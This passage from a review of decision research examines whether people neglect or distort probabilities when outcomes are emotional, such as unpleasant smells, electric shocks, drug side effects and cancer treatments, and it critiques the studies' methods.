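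Von Helversen and colleagues fitted the curve with parameters g and d and found that g was lower for smells than for money. The data were 27 times as likely if g differed between the two as if it did not. There was no clear difference in d. The paper shows the values of g only in a graph.

Careless answers could have produced some of this, since random clicking pulls every percentage towards 50%. To check, the researchers looked at choices in which few people risked the worse outcome even when the stakes were money. Random clicking would have raised that share for smells, but the share fell in these choices too. For example, 22% chose a 60% chance of their largest monetary loss over an 80% chance of their smallest, and only 16% made the same choice with the matching smells.

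Inaccurate pricing is harder to rule out. Someone who priced the worst smell too low would avoid it more than the matching sum of money, even if they treated the probabilities the same way in both cases. The prices agreed well with separate ratings of how unpleasant the smells were. People who lost a smell gamble could choose between smelling the pen and paying the price they had named. Seven of the 11 smelled it and four paid, roughly the split expected if the prices were about right, but the sample is too small to show much.

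Even if the prices were accurate, the gap may have more to do with money than with disgust. Every outcome in the experiment was either money or strongly unpleasant. Among the other studies that von Helversen and colleagues review, Abdellaoui and Emmanuel Kemel found a similar difference between money and time, which is not an obvious source of strong feeling. Michał Krawczyk used real vouchers and found that, at high stakes, people's weights differed most from those for money when the voucher was for a discount supermarket, rather than for a leisure company that people found more exciting. Perhaps people are better at using probabilities with money than with most other things.

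Other experiments with real outcomes have had mixed results. Peter Ditto and colleagues found that people who could see and smell freshly baked cookies were equally likely to gamble for them at high and low odds, while people who had only read a description gambled more at high odds. Another team failed to replicate this. Von Helversen's review also lists a real-shock experiment by Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) in which people responded little to probability, but it had no comparison outcome. If the remark in their abstract about willingness to accept a shock refers to that experiment, it does not misstate the 2001 result.

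In the smell experiment, the curve for smells was closer to the published curves for money than the experiment's own money curve was. Without their own money condition, von Helversen and colleagues could have compared the smells with published figures and concluded that the response to smells was not unusual. The 2007 researchers made that comparison for shocks, so their result is compatible with a moderate gap between shocks and money, though not with the nearly flat curve of 2001. Von Helversen and colleagues also suggest that repeated experience may shrink the gap. Participants in the shock experiment learned the outcome of every choice within seconds, while those in the smell experiment had to wait until the end.

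### Bodily responses before a shock

The early studies behind the risk-as-feelings account found that arousal depended on whether a shock was possible, not on how likely it was. In Elliott (1975), which Loewenstein and colleagues cite, heart rate before a shock did not differ between a 50% and a 100% chance.

Newer evidence suggests that people do respond to the probability of a shock. In *Sensitivity towards Fear of Electric Shock in Passive Threat Situations*, Ring and Kaernbach (2015) had 32 students play a card game against a computer. The student drew one of ten cards, numbered 1 to 10, and seven seconds later the computer drew one of the remaining nine. When the higher card won, a student with a 7 would lose to an 8, 9 or 10, a 1 in 3 chance. Losing brought a shock half the time, so her chance of a shock was 1 in 6. Over 60 rounds, the chances of a shock ranged from zero to 50% in steps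 of about 5.6 percentage points. During the wait, skin conductance, which goes up when people sweat, rose roughly in a straight line with the chance of a shock. If only the possibility of a shock mattered, skin conductance would have jumped between zero and the lowest chance, then levelled off.

Earlier skin conductance studies had contradicted one another. Bankart and Elliott (1974) gave each of four groups eight shocks, spread over 8, 11, 16 or 32 trials, and found no difference between the groups. A 1970 study found the strongest reactions in people with a 5% chance of a shock, while two studies later that decade found them in people with a 90% chance. Ring and Kaernbach note that each person in all four studies faced only one probability. Someone who hears that a shock is rare may assume it will be severe, and has no other probability to compare it with. Their own participants faced the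 whole range of probabilities, which makes the test more sensitive. But people outside a laboratory often hear about one risk at a time, and their fear may respond less to its probability than the card players' fear did.

Elliott's comparison has another weakness. Going from a 50% to a 100% chance makes a shock more likely but also removes the uncertainty, which may be unpleasant in itself, so the two changes could cancel out. The card game has the reverse problem, because likelihood and uncertainty rise together between zero and 50%. An experiment by Chandrasekhar, Berns and others (2008) helps to separate them. Ring and Kaernbach report that skin conductance in that experiment rose steadily across chances of 0%, 33%, 66% and 100%. Uncertainty is about the same at 33% and 66% and disappears at 100%, so it cannot explain the steady rise.

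Heart rate may also be a poor measure of this kind of fear. In *Centralized gaze as an adaptive component of defensive states in humans* (2022), heart rate did not reliably differ between trials with an unavoidable shock and trials with no shock. It changed markedly only when people could act to avoid the shock. If heart rate barely differs between a certain shock and none, finding no difference between a 50% and a 100% chance of shock is weak evidence of probability neglect. Early studies did find higher heart rates before stronger shocks, so the measure has some value, but the skin conductance results are more convincing. They suggest that bodily fear does respond to probability when people experience several probabilities in turn. None of these experiments used chances as small as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so they don't show whether bodily fear distinguishes between the two.

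People's reports of their own worry fit the older view better. Besides the investors whose worry hardly changed with the odds, Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study by Lennart Sjöberg that found a similar difference between people's judgments of risk and their reported worry. Those ratings did not concern an imminent shock, so they may differ from the skin conductance results because the threat was different or because worry and sweating are different reactions.

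### From arousal to choice

People's choices can be sensitive to probability even when their feelings aren't, as the investors' prices showed. The reverse is also possible. A person's palms might sweat more at a 50% chance of a shock than at a 5% chance, yet she might choose the milder shock every time, whatever the odds. Ring and Kaernbach's participants had no decision to make while they waited, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know how such a bodily signal would affect one.

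The shock experiment came closer to linking people's emotional reactions to their choices. In *Nonlinear neurobiological probability weighting functions for aversive outcomes* (2008), Berns, Capra and colleagues used brain activity recorded while people only viewed the lotteries to predict their later choices, and got 79% of them right. But that brain activity may reflect either fear or a calm assessment of the odds. The smell experiment found flatter probability weighting for smells but recorded no bodily responses, so it cannot show that disgust was the cause. It would be useful to test whether the people who react most strongly to an outcome are also those whose choices depend least on its probability.

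## Choosing between drugs with unpleasant side effects

In the smell experiment, people still responded to probability when the outcome was a smell, but less than when it was money. The weaker average response could come from everyone using the odds a little less, or from a few people ignoring them entirely. Experiments on drug side effects are the best attempt to distinguish these explanations, because the researchers tried to work out which rule each person followed.

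### Matching side effects to sums of money

Pachur and colleagues ran three such experiments. In the first, they asked 40 students in Basel to imagine that they were ill and could take either of two equally effective drugs. One always caused a particular side effect and the other caused none. The students said how much extra they would pay for a packet of the drug without the side effect. Across 12 side effects, the median extra amount ranged from 10 Swiss francs for fatigue to 50 for memory loss.

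The students then made 13 choices between two drugs, each with some chance of causing one side effect. They also made the same 13 choices with money, with each side effect replaced by a loss equal to the price that student had put on it. A student who treats both kinds of outcome alike should choose the same way in both versions. At the end, the students rated how much each side effect and each loss would upset them.

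Suppose a student would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She must choose between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and a drug with a 10% chance of insomnia. In the money version, she chooses between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. The table shows how three rules score the options; lower scores are better. The last rule uses the weighting curve with g = 0.34 and d = 1.

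| Rule | Fever at 15% | Insomnia at 10% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 3.0 | 2.5 | Insomnia |
| Minimax | 20 | 25 | Fever |
| Flattened curve | 7.1 | 8.0 | Fever |

A student who multiplies prices by probabilities would choose the drug that might cause insomnia, while one who follows minimax would choose the drug that might cause fever. Minimax compares only the worst outcome of each drug, so the choice would be the same even if fever were certain and insomnia had a 1% chance. The researchers used prices from a pilot group to set up most problems so that the drug with the worse side effect had the smaller expected loss.

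Pachur and colleagues point out that if people give small probabilities too much weight, it might help to draw attention away from those probabilities when explaining risks. If people ignore probabilities, a doctor should draw attention to them, for example by showing a grid of 100 figures with the affected patients coloured in.

### Reversed preferences

In the first experiment, the students reversed 46% of their choices on average between the money and drug versions. They picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems. The second experiment used pleasant outcomes, hotel extras such as a sauna or a sea view that people might win in a raffle. The third repeated the first with more students and recorded what they looked at.

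Pachur and colleagues then sorted people by which of two rules best fitted their choices. One rule was expected value. The other ignored probability, and was minimax for side effects and "maximax" (choosing the option with the best possible prize) for hotel extras. They classified people as guessing or using another strategy if neither rule described their choices better than chance.

| Experiment | People | Choices reversed | Expected value, money | Expected value, other | Outcomes only, money | Outcomes only, other |
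|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 40 | 46% | 60% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| Hotel extras | 80 | 37% | 94% | 59% | 4% | 39% |
| Side effects again | 96 | 43% | 73% | 20% | 21% | 76% |

The number of reversals is less striking than it looks, because people choose inconsistently even when nothing important has changed. In a later experiment with 153 Belgian students, Philips, Pachur and colleagues estimated how often people departed from the rule that best fitted their choices (*Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, 2025). The median was about 23% for drugs and 17% for money. If these departures were independent, someone who used the same rule in both versions and departed from it at those rates would still reverse about 32% of her choices.

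The direction of the reversals is better evidence. When expected value and minimax favored different options, a student who reversed her choice could have followed expected value for money and minimax for drugs, or the other way round. Random slips would produce both patterns about equally often. In both side-effect experiments, 86% of these reversals went from expected value for money to minimax for drugs. The corresponding figure for hotel extras was 90%.

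The gap has turned up in every later experiment of this kind. Frank and Pachur (2023), in *Medical Versus Financial Risky Decision Making in Older and Younger Adults*, registered their study in advance and found the gap in both 100 people aged 65 to 80 and 100 aged 18 to 29. However, Thorsten Pachur is an author of most of these experiments, and they share a method and a list of side effects. The smell experiment is a useful check because a different team ran it with real outcomes.

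The evidence that people choose differently is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that 76% of them ignored probability is much weaker, for two reasons. First, expected value and minimax disagreed on only about five of the 13 problems for the average student, because students' own prices often differed from the pilot group's. Second, expected value was the only rule considered that used probability, and it requires people to use probability perfectly. In the pair above, a student with d = 1 would choose fever whenever her g was below about 0.62, assuming that her dislike of an outcome is proportional to its price. Her choice would count towards minimax even though she had used the probabilities.

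### Clicks on outcomes and probabilities

The third experiment measured more directly what people attended to. For each problem, the students saw eight closed boxes, four containing outcomes and four containing probabilities, and had to click on a box to see inside. Someone who follows minimax has no need to open the probability boxes.

| Average clicks per problem | Money | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
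| On outcomes | 5.58 | 4.46 |
| On probabilities | 5.53 | 4.00 |
| Probability share | 50% | 47% |

Students clicked on probabilities 28% less often when choosing between drugs, which Pachur and colleagues take as support for probability neglect. But they also clicked on outcomes 20% less often, so the share of clicks that went to probabilities hardly changed. Even the students whom the researchers classified as following minimax clicked on probabilities 4.4 times per problem, and four clicks are enough to open every probability box once. Those classified as following expected value clicked on them 5.2 times.

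The order of the clicks also shifted slightly with drugs. Students more often compared one side effect with the other, which fits a simpler way of choosing. They less often moved between a side effect and its own probability, as they might if they were combining the two. The clicks show that students did not avoid the probabilities, but they don't show how much the probabilities influenced their choices. A student could open all the boxes out of habit and then decide on the side effects alone.

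### A flattened curve or no curve at all

To tell distorted weighting from neglect, researchers must compare minimax with prospect theory, which allows a flattened probability-weighting curve. Pachur and colleagues made this comparison, but they pooled everyone's choices because 13 choices were too few to fit a curve for each student. Prospect theory fit the choices about money much better than minimax did, but the two models fit the choices about side effects equally well.

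The tie is less informative than it seems because the models made nearly the same predictions. The best-fitting g for side effects was 0.001 in both experiments, which is practically strict neglect. For hotel extras, g was about 0.6 whether the prize was an amenity or money, and prospect theory fitted the amenity choices clearly better than maximax. Like the failed replication of the kiss study, this is a reason to doubt that pleasant outcomes make people neglect probability.

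Prospect theory can predict the same choices as minimax because its probability-weighting curve is adjustable. Researchers can only distinguish the two with problems where a moderately flat curve leads to a different choice than minimax, which requires very unequal probabilities. For example, if the chance of fever in the earlier problem is 98% and the chance of insomnia is 3%, then with g = 0.34 and d = 1 the scores are 15.8 for fever and 5.9 for insomnia. Prospect theory therefore predicts that the student will risk insomnia, while someone who follows minimax will still pick fever.

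Suter and colleagues built their experiment around such problems. They gave 82 students 44 choices between drugs and 44 matching choices between losses, with probabilities as low as 0.3%, and fitted both models to each student separately. Prospect theory has four adjustable numbers and minimax has one, so they used a score that penalises a model for each extra number. They left a student unclassified if neither model predicted that student's choices better than a coin toss.

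Prospect theory best described about 94% of the students when they chose between amounts of money. When they chose between drugs, it best described 25 students, minimax best described 22, and neither described 35, based on the percentages. Strict probability neglect, represented by minimax, therefore best described about a quarter of the students, far fewer than the 76% in the earlier experiment.

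Even that quarter is uncertain. Half of the students saw only the names of the side effects. Among those in this half who were classified as following minimax, the median student's choices favoured minimax over prospect theory by about 6 to 1, a lead of 3.6 points on the penalised score. Prospect theory fitted the choices better by almost 8 points before the penalty, but lost 11.4 points for its three extra parameters. Some of these students may therefore have been using probabilities a little.

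The penalty also helps explain why so many students were unclassified. Prospect theory's average score for drug choices was about 44 before the penalty and 59 after it, barely better than the 61 for tossing a coin. Many of the unclassified students probably weren't guessing, but their choices were too irregular for the model's better fit to outweigh the penalty. Suter and colleagues also tried a model that blends two reactions, one to outcomes multiplied by their probabilities and one to outcomes alone. The second reaction got a weight of 0.44 for drugs and 0.20 for money, which is consistent with a dread that doesn't vary with the odds. However, the blend didn't describe people better than the other models, and it left just as many students unclassified.

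The fitted curves show how much weight the average student gave to the probabilities. The weights below are calculated from the average g and d for money (0.49 and 1.72) and for drugs (0.34 and 5.58) among students who saw no prices beside the side effects.

| | Weight at 3% | Weight at 98% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.03 | 0.98 | 33-fold |
| Money | 0.24 | 0.92 | 3.9-fold |
| Drugs | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.5-fold |

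Someone with the drug curve would rather take a 98% chance of a mild side effect than a 3% chance of one she disliked more than about 1.5 times as much, which is close to minimax in practice. The flatter slope is only part of the reason. Much of what looks like indifference to probability is a strong reaction to any chance at all of an unpleasant outcome. Lowering only g from its money value to its drug value would cut the rise in weight from 3.9-fold to 2.5-fold, while raising only d would cut it to 1.9-fold.

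The high curve also makes the experiment less able to distinguish minimax from prospect theory. Suter and colleagues had checked that the two models would disagree for any g between 0.3 and 1, but only with d at 1. With d above 5, the models agree more often.

A smaller study offers better estimates for individuals. Suter, Pachur and colleagues (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes*, gave 23 people in Oslo 84 choices about money and 84 about drugs. The study used only four side effects, so the same pairs came up repeatedly with different probabilities. The average g was 0.77 for money and 0.43 for drugs, and 19 of the 23 people had a lower g for drugs. Six people had a g of 0.15 or less for drugs, which is close to strict neglect. The rest were sensitive to probability to varying degrees.

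Six out of 23 is again about a quarter, though the agreement may be partly luck, because the samples are small and the cut-off of 0.15 is arbitrary. Still, both experiments suggest that some people nearly ignore the probability of a side effect, and that many others weight it along a curve that is flatter, higher or both. Distorted weighting is the better general description, with strict neglect as its extreme case.

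### How the curve changes with the side effect

If neglect is the end of a scale, worse side effects should push people further along it. Fuławka and Pachur (2022), in *An Affective Probability Weighting Function for Risky Choice with Nonmonetary Outcomes*, built this into the weighting curve. They let each outcome have its own g, calculated from a person's rating of how upsetting the outcome would be:

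g for the outcome = (baseline g)^(rating / 10)

In the new model, with a baseline of 0.2, g is 0.2 for a side effect rated 10, 0.45 for one rated 5, and 0.85 for one rated 1. The height of the curve rises in proportion to the rating. The model needs no extra adjustable numbers because the ratings come from the participants.

Fuławka and Pachur tested the formula on choices from two earlier experiments and found that it predicted them better than a fixed curve. In one experiment, the fitted curve was almost a straight line for the mildest side effects and close to neglect of probability for the worst. The better predictions support the idea that sensitivity falls as outcomes get worse. The nearly straight line is weaker evidence because the formula more or less guarantees it, since raising almost any baseline to the power 0.1 gives a number fairly close to 1.

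The same paper included a more realistic task. Real drugs usually have several possible side effects, and more than 90% of side effects have a probability below 10%. Fuławka and Pachur therefore analysed 92 people's choices between drugs that each had two possible side effects, with probabilities from 0.3% to 9.6%. The weighting curve was almost entirely flat over this range. People seemed to weigh a side effect by how bad it was, and even a thirtyfold difference in probability had little effect on their choices.

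This result is the strongest sign of probability neglect in any of the drug experiments, and it concerns the kind of choice that patients face. But the experiment didn't include a version with money, and participants might have responded just as little to the odds of losing four different sums. The insurance studies showed that people have trouble telling small probabilities apart even when nothing frightening is involved, and four side effects with four probabilities are a lot to keep in mind.

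*Beyond Lotteries* reports an eye-tracking study of 68 people that gives some support to the idea that probability neglect is a matter of degree. The more upsetting the worst side effect in a problem was, the less people looked at the probabilities. This finding compares side effects with each other, so it isn't confounded by the many differences between drugs and money.

### Whether the prices were right

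All of these comparisons with money depend on the prices assigned to the outcomes. Pricing the worst outcomes too low could make the comparisons misleading, as it could with the smells.

The student who priced fever at 20 francs and insomnia at 25 might actually mind insomnia as much as losing 40 francs. Her expected losses would then be 3.0 francs for fever and 4.0 for insomnia, so she should choose the drug that risks fever. In the money version, she should still risk losing the 25 francs. She would have used the probabilities correctly in both choices, but the researchers would see a reversal in the direction of minimax.

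The prices may have been too low. Students rated every side effect as more upsetting than losing the sum they had said they would pay to avoid it. The average ratings were 9.5 and 7.5 out of 10 for memory loss, and 5.0 and 3.9 for fever. The researchers reasonably use these ratings to show that side effects are affect-rich. But someone who would be much more upset by memory loss than by losing 50 francs might be expected to pay more than 50 francs to avoid it. Perhaps the students were thinking of what a packet of medicine normally costs. The difference in ratings was also larger for most of the severe side effects, and underpricing those would produce false signs of minimax.

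Pachur and colleagues have a partial answer. If the prices were merely noisy, more students should have appeared to be guessing when choosing between drugs, but this didn't happen in their experiments. They also cite a study by Pachur and Mirta Galesic, who asked people for their prices twice and found that the gap was unrelated to how consistent the two answers were. Neither finding addresses the possibility that the prices were consistently too low.

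Fitting a curve helps more, because wrong prices should mainly affect the model's estimate of how bad outcomes are and leave its estimate of sensitivity to probability intact. However, the fitted models allowed the badness of an outcome to grow more slowly than its price, but never faster. Where people had underpriced the worst side effects, the models could not correct for it, and the fit might have flattened or raised the probability weighting curve instead. In the first experiment, the parameter for how fast the badness of side effects grows with price was at its upper limit. In the third, it was well below the limit and the weighting curve was equally flat, so underpricing is unlikely to explain everything.

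The problem affects the Oslo study less, because the same few side effects appeared with many different probabilities. A wrong price might make someone avoid memory problems too often, but it would not stop her from responding when their probability fell from 95% to 5%. Her response would be harder to see only if she disliked memory problems so much that she avoided them at every probability offered.

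### Words and numbers

Another objection is that people may respond less to probability whenever the outcome isn't a number, however dull it is. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that people can easily combine "25 francs" with "10%" to estimate roughly what a gamble is worth, but can't combine "insomnia" with "10%" as easily. The 2001 shock study compared a shock with a sum of money, so its result might have had nothing to do with fear.

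McGraw and colleagues have evidence for this from ordinary consumer goods. According to Suter and colleagues, people in one of the McGraw experiments who first put a monetary value on an item were later as sensitive to the probability of winning it as to the probability of winning cash. Valuing the item in money was apparently enough to remove the difference in sensitivity.

Students in the drug experiments also set prices first, and the gap remained. But they priced 12 side effects at the start and may have forgotten their prices by the time they chose between drugs. Suter and colleagues therefore showed 40 of their 82 students each side effect with the student's own price next to it, such as "fever (15 francs)". The other 42 saw only the side effect.

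The prices made almost no difference. The average g for drugs was 0.35 with prices and 0.34 without, and the two groups reversed their choices about equally often. Minimax best described 22.5% of those who saw prices and 31% of those who did not, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect. The confidence interval for how often people chose the option with the better expected value excludes an effect of the prices half as big as the gap between drugs and money, but not one a third as big.

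Showing participants their own prices for the side effects on screen is a good answer to the claim that people respond less to probability because they have no number to work with. It is a weaker answer to the broader point that people think about money differently from other things. A student who reads "fever (15 francs)" can ignore the figure and picture a week in bed. The task did not require her to use the price, and Suter and colleagues did not test whether she did.

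Comparing outcomes of the same kind is a better way to show that feelings matter. Suter and colleagues did this by splitting the problems according to how upsetting the outcomes were.

| Value of g | Less upsetting | More upsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of money | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Side effects | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The drop in sensitivity to probability within each row is large for money and small for side effects, and it can't come from the difference between words and numbers. People were clearly more sensitive to probability with money than with side effects when outcomes were less upsetting, as McGraw and colleagues would expect, but the two were almost the same when outcomes were more upsetting.

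The drop for money is hard to interpret, though, because the more upsetting losses were also much larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15. High stakes could change how people use probabilities even without emotion. *Beyond Lotteries* also presents a revised version of prospect theory that uses ratings of how upsetting the outcomes are and lets the weighting curve depend on them. The revision improved predictions for choices about side effects but not for choices about money. It should have improved both if upsetting losses of money flattened the curve as much as the table suggests.

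Dafina Petrova and colleagues came closer to isolating feeling by asking people to price insurance for a camera that was either a present from a grandparent or ordered from a website. Fuławka and Pachur report that people who imagined the present had a slightly higher curve and were less sensitive to probability. Since the object and format were the same in both cases, this suggests that feelings alone have a fairly small effect, although insuring a sentimental camera is very different from risking memory loss.

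The objection is therefore partly right. A missing number doesn't explain the gap between drugs and money, but some of the gap probably exists because people are unusually good at using probabilities with money. The rest may well come from emotion, though the experiments don't show how much.

### Hurry, arousal and brain activity

Strong feelings might use up mental capacity and so lead people to simplify their choices. Philips and colleagues reasoned that if this were so, rushing people should widen the gap. They told 80 students to choose as fast as they could and 73 to take their time. The rushed students took a median of 3.0 seconds per choice, compared with 4.8 for the others.

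The gap stayed about the same. The rule that ignored probability was to choose the drug whose side effect the student had rated as less upsetting. It best described 61% of the rushed students and 62% of the others. As in the earlier experiments, the only other rule tested was expected value, so these figures probably overstate how many people ignored the odds.

Philips and colleagues conclude that limited mental capacity does not cause the gap, which is plausible, but the test was mild. Earlier studies had found that time pressure makes people use simpler rules when choosing about money, but in this study it had no clear effect on those choices either. The rushed students also did not report feeling more stressed. Being told to hurry may have made them work faster without straining their mental capacity. Still, the results suggest that more time to decide would not by itself make patients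 pay more attention to probabilities.

The Oslo researchers looked for signs of emotion in brain activity. The amygdala, a region that responds to fear among other things, was more active when people chose between drugs than when they chose between monetary losses. Regions that earlier studies had linked to mental arithmetic were more active for money, and activity in some of them rose and fell with the decision weights. These results fit the idea that people rely on emotion when choosing between drugs but calculate when choosing between monetary losses. They would also fit McGraw and colleagues' argument, since the money problems contained more numbers to calculate with.

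Philips (2025), in *The Role of Future-Oriented Affect in Decision-Making*, measured skin conductance while people made choices about drugs and about money. Responses were larger for drugs among the 53 people with usable recordings, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Earlier research relied mostly on people's ratings of how upset they would be if an outcome happened, which is different from being upset while choosing. Philips compared average responses in the two tasks, so the result does not show that people who reacted most strongly paid least attention to the odds. Contrary to her prediction, people with more variable heart rates, which psychologists treat as a sign of better control over emotions, were no less likely to switch to the simpler rule for drugs.

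## Patients' and physicians' choices about treatments

Participants in the drug experiments imagined taking the drugs themselves. If strong feelings made them neglect probabilities, people choosing for someone else should pay more attention to probabilities, because another person's memory loss is less upsetting than one's own. Physicians might also pay more attention to them, since they work with risk figures.

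### Choosing drugs for someone else

Popovic, Pachur and Gaissmaier (2019), in *The gap between medical and monetary choices under risk persists*, compared choices for oneself and for others among 317 students in Konstanz. Each student made 20 choices between drugs and 20 between matched sums of money. In one study, about half of them chose for a fellow student they didn't know well. In the other, about half made recommendations to a student while imagining they were a physician or a financial adviser, but neither study included real physicians.

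The gap between drugs and money was about the same in every role. Students reversed 40% of their choices in the first study and 44% in the second, with no clear difference between choosing for themselves and for others. Far fewer followed expected value for drugs than for money, whoever would take the drug. The one exception was that participants acting as financial advisers followed expected value somewhat less often than those making choices about their own money.

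Popovic and colleagues compared only expected value and minimax, so they did not estimate g for each role, but they did measure interest in probabilities more directly. About half of the students were not told the probabilities and instead pressed a key to draw sample results from each drug, such as "diarrhoea" or "no side effect", as often as they liked. Someone who cares only about outcomes can stop once she has seen them. The students drew about 30 samples per problem. They drew fewer for drugs than for money, and the drop was similar whether they were choosing for themselves or for someone else.

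In her thesis, *Judgments and Decisions about Risk* (2019), Popovic concludes that the difference between drugs and money "does not seem to be an affect gap". That conclusion is too strong, because changing the role hardly changed people's feelings, and such a small change would be unlikely to alter many choices. Averaged over the 12 side effects, ratings of how upset people would be fell from 6.2 to 6.0 out of 10 in the first study and from 6.3 to 5.9 in the second.

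The same ratings also fit poorly with the emotional explanation. In the first study, people choosing for themselves rated the side effects only 0.2 points more upsetting than the matching losses, yet their choices about the two were very different. Something other than feeling may cause most of the gap, or the ratings may not have measured the feelings that matter. The question used the German word *verärgert*, which is closer to "annoyed" than to "frightened".

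### Avoiding a colostomy at the cost of survival

Real treatments also differ in how well they work, so a patient who avoids a vivid complication may accept a higher risk of death. In *Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* (2006), Amsterlaw, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues asked people to imagine having colon cancer and choose between two operations. One possible complication was a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag.

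| Result | Operation A | Operation B |
|---|---|---|
| Cured without complications | 80% | 80% |
| Cured, with a colostomy | 1% | 0% |
| Cured, with chronic diarrhoea | 1% | 0% |
| Cured, with occasional bowel obstruction | 1% | 0% |
| Cured, with a wound infection | 1% | 0% |
| Death from the cancer | 16% | 20% |

Of every 100 patients, operation A saves four who would die after operation B, but leaves them with a complication. Anyone who would rather live with these complications than die should therefore choose A, but 51% of the 87 people in the first survey chose B. In a later survey, 71 of 77 people said that living with each complication was better than being dead. Minutes later, 49% of the 77 chose B, so at least two in five contradicted their stated preference.

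Most people who chose B said they wanted to avoid complications. Some added that death rates of 16% and 20% were practically the same. These people had read the probabilities and dismissed the difference, so they did not neglect probability in the strict sense. A rise from 0% to 4% may look bigger than a rise from 16% to 20%.

Amsterlaw and colleagues tried to test whether people were giving too much weight to the step from no risk to a small one. They gave operation B a 0.25% chance of each complication and lowered its death rate to 19%, so that neither operation was free of complications. Again, 51% chose B. But an ordinary weighting curve predicts little change. If people weight each outcome separately with g = 0.5 and d = 1, they should choose B in the original version when they consider a complication at least 8% as bad as death, and in the new version when they consider it at least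 13% as bad. Only people between those two values would switch, so the result is weak evidence for or against such a curve.

The surveys also don't show that vividness caused the choices, because no respondents read a less vivid description of the same complications. Amsterlaw and colleagues suggest disgust as one possible cause. Another is that people especially resent harm from a treatment that is supposed to help them.

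People with cancer may be more willing to put up with unpleasant treatment than healthy people imagine. In *Visual Aids for Multimodal Treatment Options to Support Decision Making of Patients*, 102 people with colorectal cancer and 265 healthy people chose between surgery alone and surgery followed by chemotherapy, which offered a 5% survival advantage. Of the patients, 77% chose chemotherapy, compared with 71% of the healthy people who answered individually and 49% of those who answered in an auditorium. The setting apparently mattered more than having cancer, so this is only weak evidence about patients.

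### What physicians choose and what they recommend

In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave the colon cancer problem to 242 US primary care physicians. They randomly assigned some to imagine they had the cancer and others to recommend an operation to a patient.

Another 698 physicians considered a new strain of bird flu that kills 10% of those infected and puts 30% in hospital. A treatment halves both figures but kills 1% of patients and permanently paralyses 4%. It therefore reduces total deaths from 10% to 6% and leaves 4% paralysed. As in the cancer problem, four in every 100 patients survive with a complication instead of dying.

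| Option with more deaths | Chose it for themselves | Recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Colon cancer, operation B | 37.8% | 24.5% |
| Bird flu, no treatment | 62.9% | 48.5% |

Physicians were more likely to favour the option with the higher survival rate when advising a patient than when choosing for themselves, by 13 percentage points for cancer and 14 for flu. Refusing the flu treatment isn't clearly a mistake, since a person might reasonably prefer a higher risk of death to a 4% risk of permanent paralysis. So Ubel and colleagues don't claim that physicians always decide better for others. Choosing operation B for cancer is harder to defend, because most people consider the other operation's complications better than death.

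Medical training seems to help a little with the cancer problem. About 38% of the physicians chose operation B for themselves, compared with about half of the public. In the first survey by Amsterlaw and colleagues, 39% of health care workers chose it, compared with 58% of the other respondents, a difference just short of statistical significance.

However, the recommendations don't show that physicians use probabilities more when advising a patient. Each physician saw only one set of probabilities, so Ubel and colleagues couldn't measure how responses changed with the odds. A physician who always recommends the option with the fewest deaths would choose operation A whether the total probability of complications was 4% or 40%. She would be giving death more weight without being more sensitive to probability.

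Choosing for others doesn't generally make people reason better about risk. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined the results of many experiments. They found that people made different medical choices for others than for themselves when outcomes were described as losses, but not when they were described as gains. They found no overall difference in financial decisions.

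### Less feeling, more skill or more responsibility

Physicians' recommendations could differ from patients' choices because another person's illness arouses less emotion, because physicians are better with numbers, or because they are responsible for what happens to the patient.

Skill with numbers can't explain why physicians' recommendations differ from their own choices, because random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled. Laypeople show a similar shift. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked members of the public to imagine being a patient, a physician, a medical director or a parent. Those choosing for others were more willing to accept a vaccine or chemotherapy that lowered the overall risk, although they had no medical training and could not be sued.

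Amsterlaw and colleagues found no significant link between choosing operation B and either education or mathematical ability, so skill may not explain why physicians chose it less often than the public did. Physicians may instead be less horrified by a colostomy because they have met people who live with one.

The best evidence for the role of responsibility comes from a study of 80 general practitioners and 80 patients in Spain. *On defensive decision making* (Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, 2014) found that the doctors chose more cautious treatments for their patients than for themselves. Their choices for patients did not follow other doctors' predictions of what patients would choose, so the doctors were not cautious mainly because they misjudged what patients wanted. They said they feared legal consequences, although people don't always know why they decided as they did.

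In one experiment, an attempt to increase participants' sense of responsibility had little effect. In *Exploring How Accountability Affects the Medical Decisions We Make for Other People*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 86 people at the University of Nottingham to choose between staying ill and taking a treatment that would either cure or kill. For severe conditions such as paraplegia, the control group accepted the treatment for themselves when the chance of a cure was above about 55%, but required about 67% for another student.

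That 12-point gap was 15 points among participants told they would be legally responsible for a death, and 17 among those told to think of the patient's family. Chance could easily have produced these differences between the groups. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and participants in the control group had often thought about the family anyway, so the reminder may have added little. Across all participants, those who thought more about legal consequences were more cautious for others relative to themselves, but the correlation was modest (0.25).

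Weaker feelings about another person's illness could also explain much of this, but they should shift everyone's recommendations in the same direction. In *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, healthy people and physicians considered an intensive cancer therapy with a 1% chance of benefit. Among healthy people, 10% would take it themselves and 21% would recommend it, compared with 7% and 3% of physicians. This reversal suggests that the physician's role itself affects recommendations, though the percentages are small.

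*Physicians' views and knowledge on the antibiotic treatment of pneumonia* (2024) cites an Israeli study in which over two thirds of physicians would not want a feeding tube if they had advanced dementia. The paper suggests that social norms, employers and patients' families influence how physicians treat patients, and that physicians feel free of these pressures when they decide about their own care.

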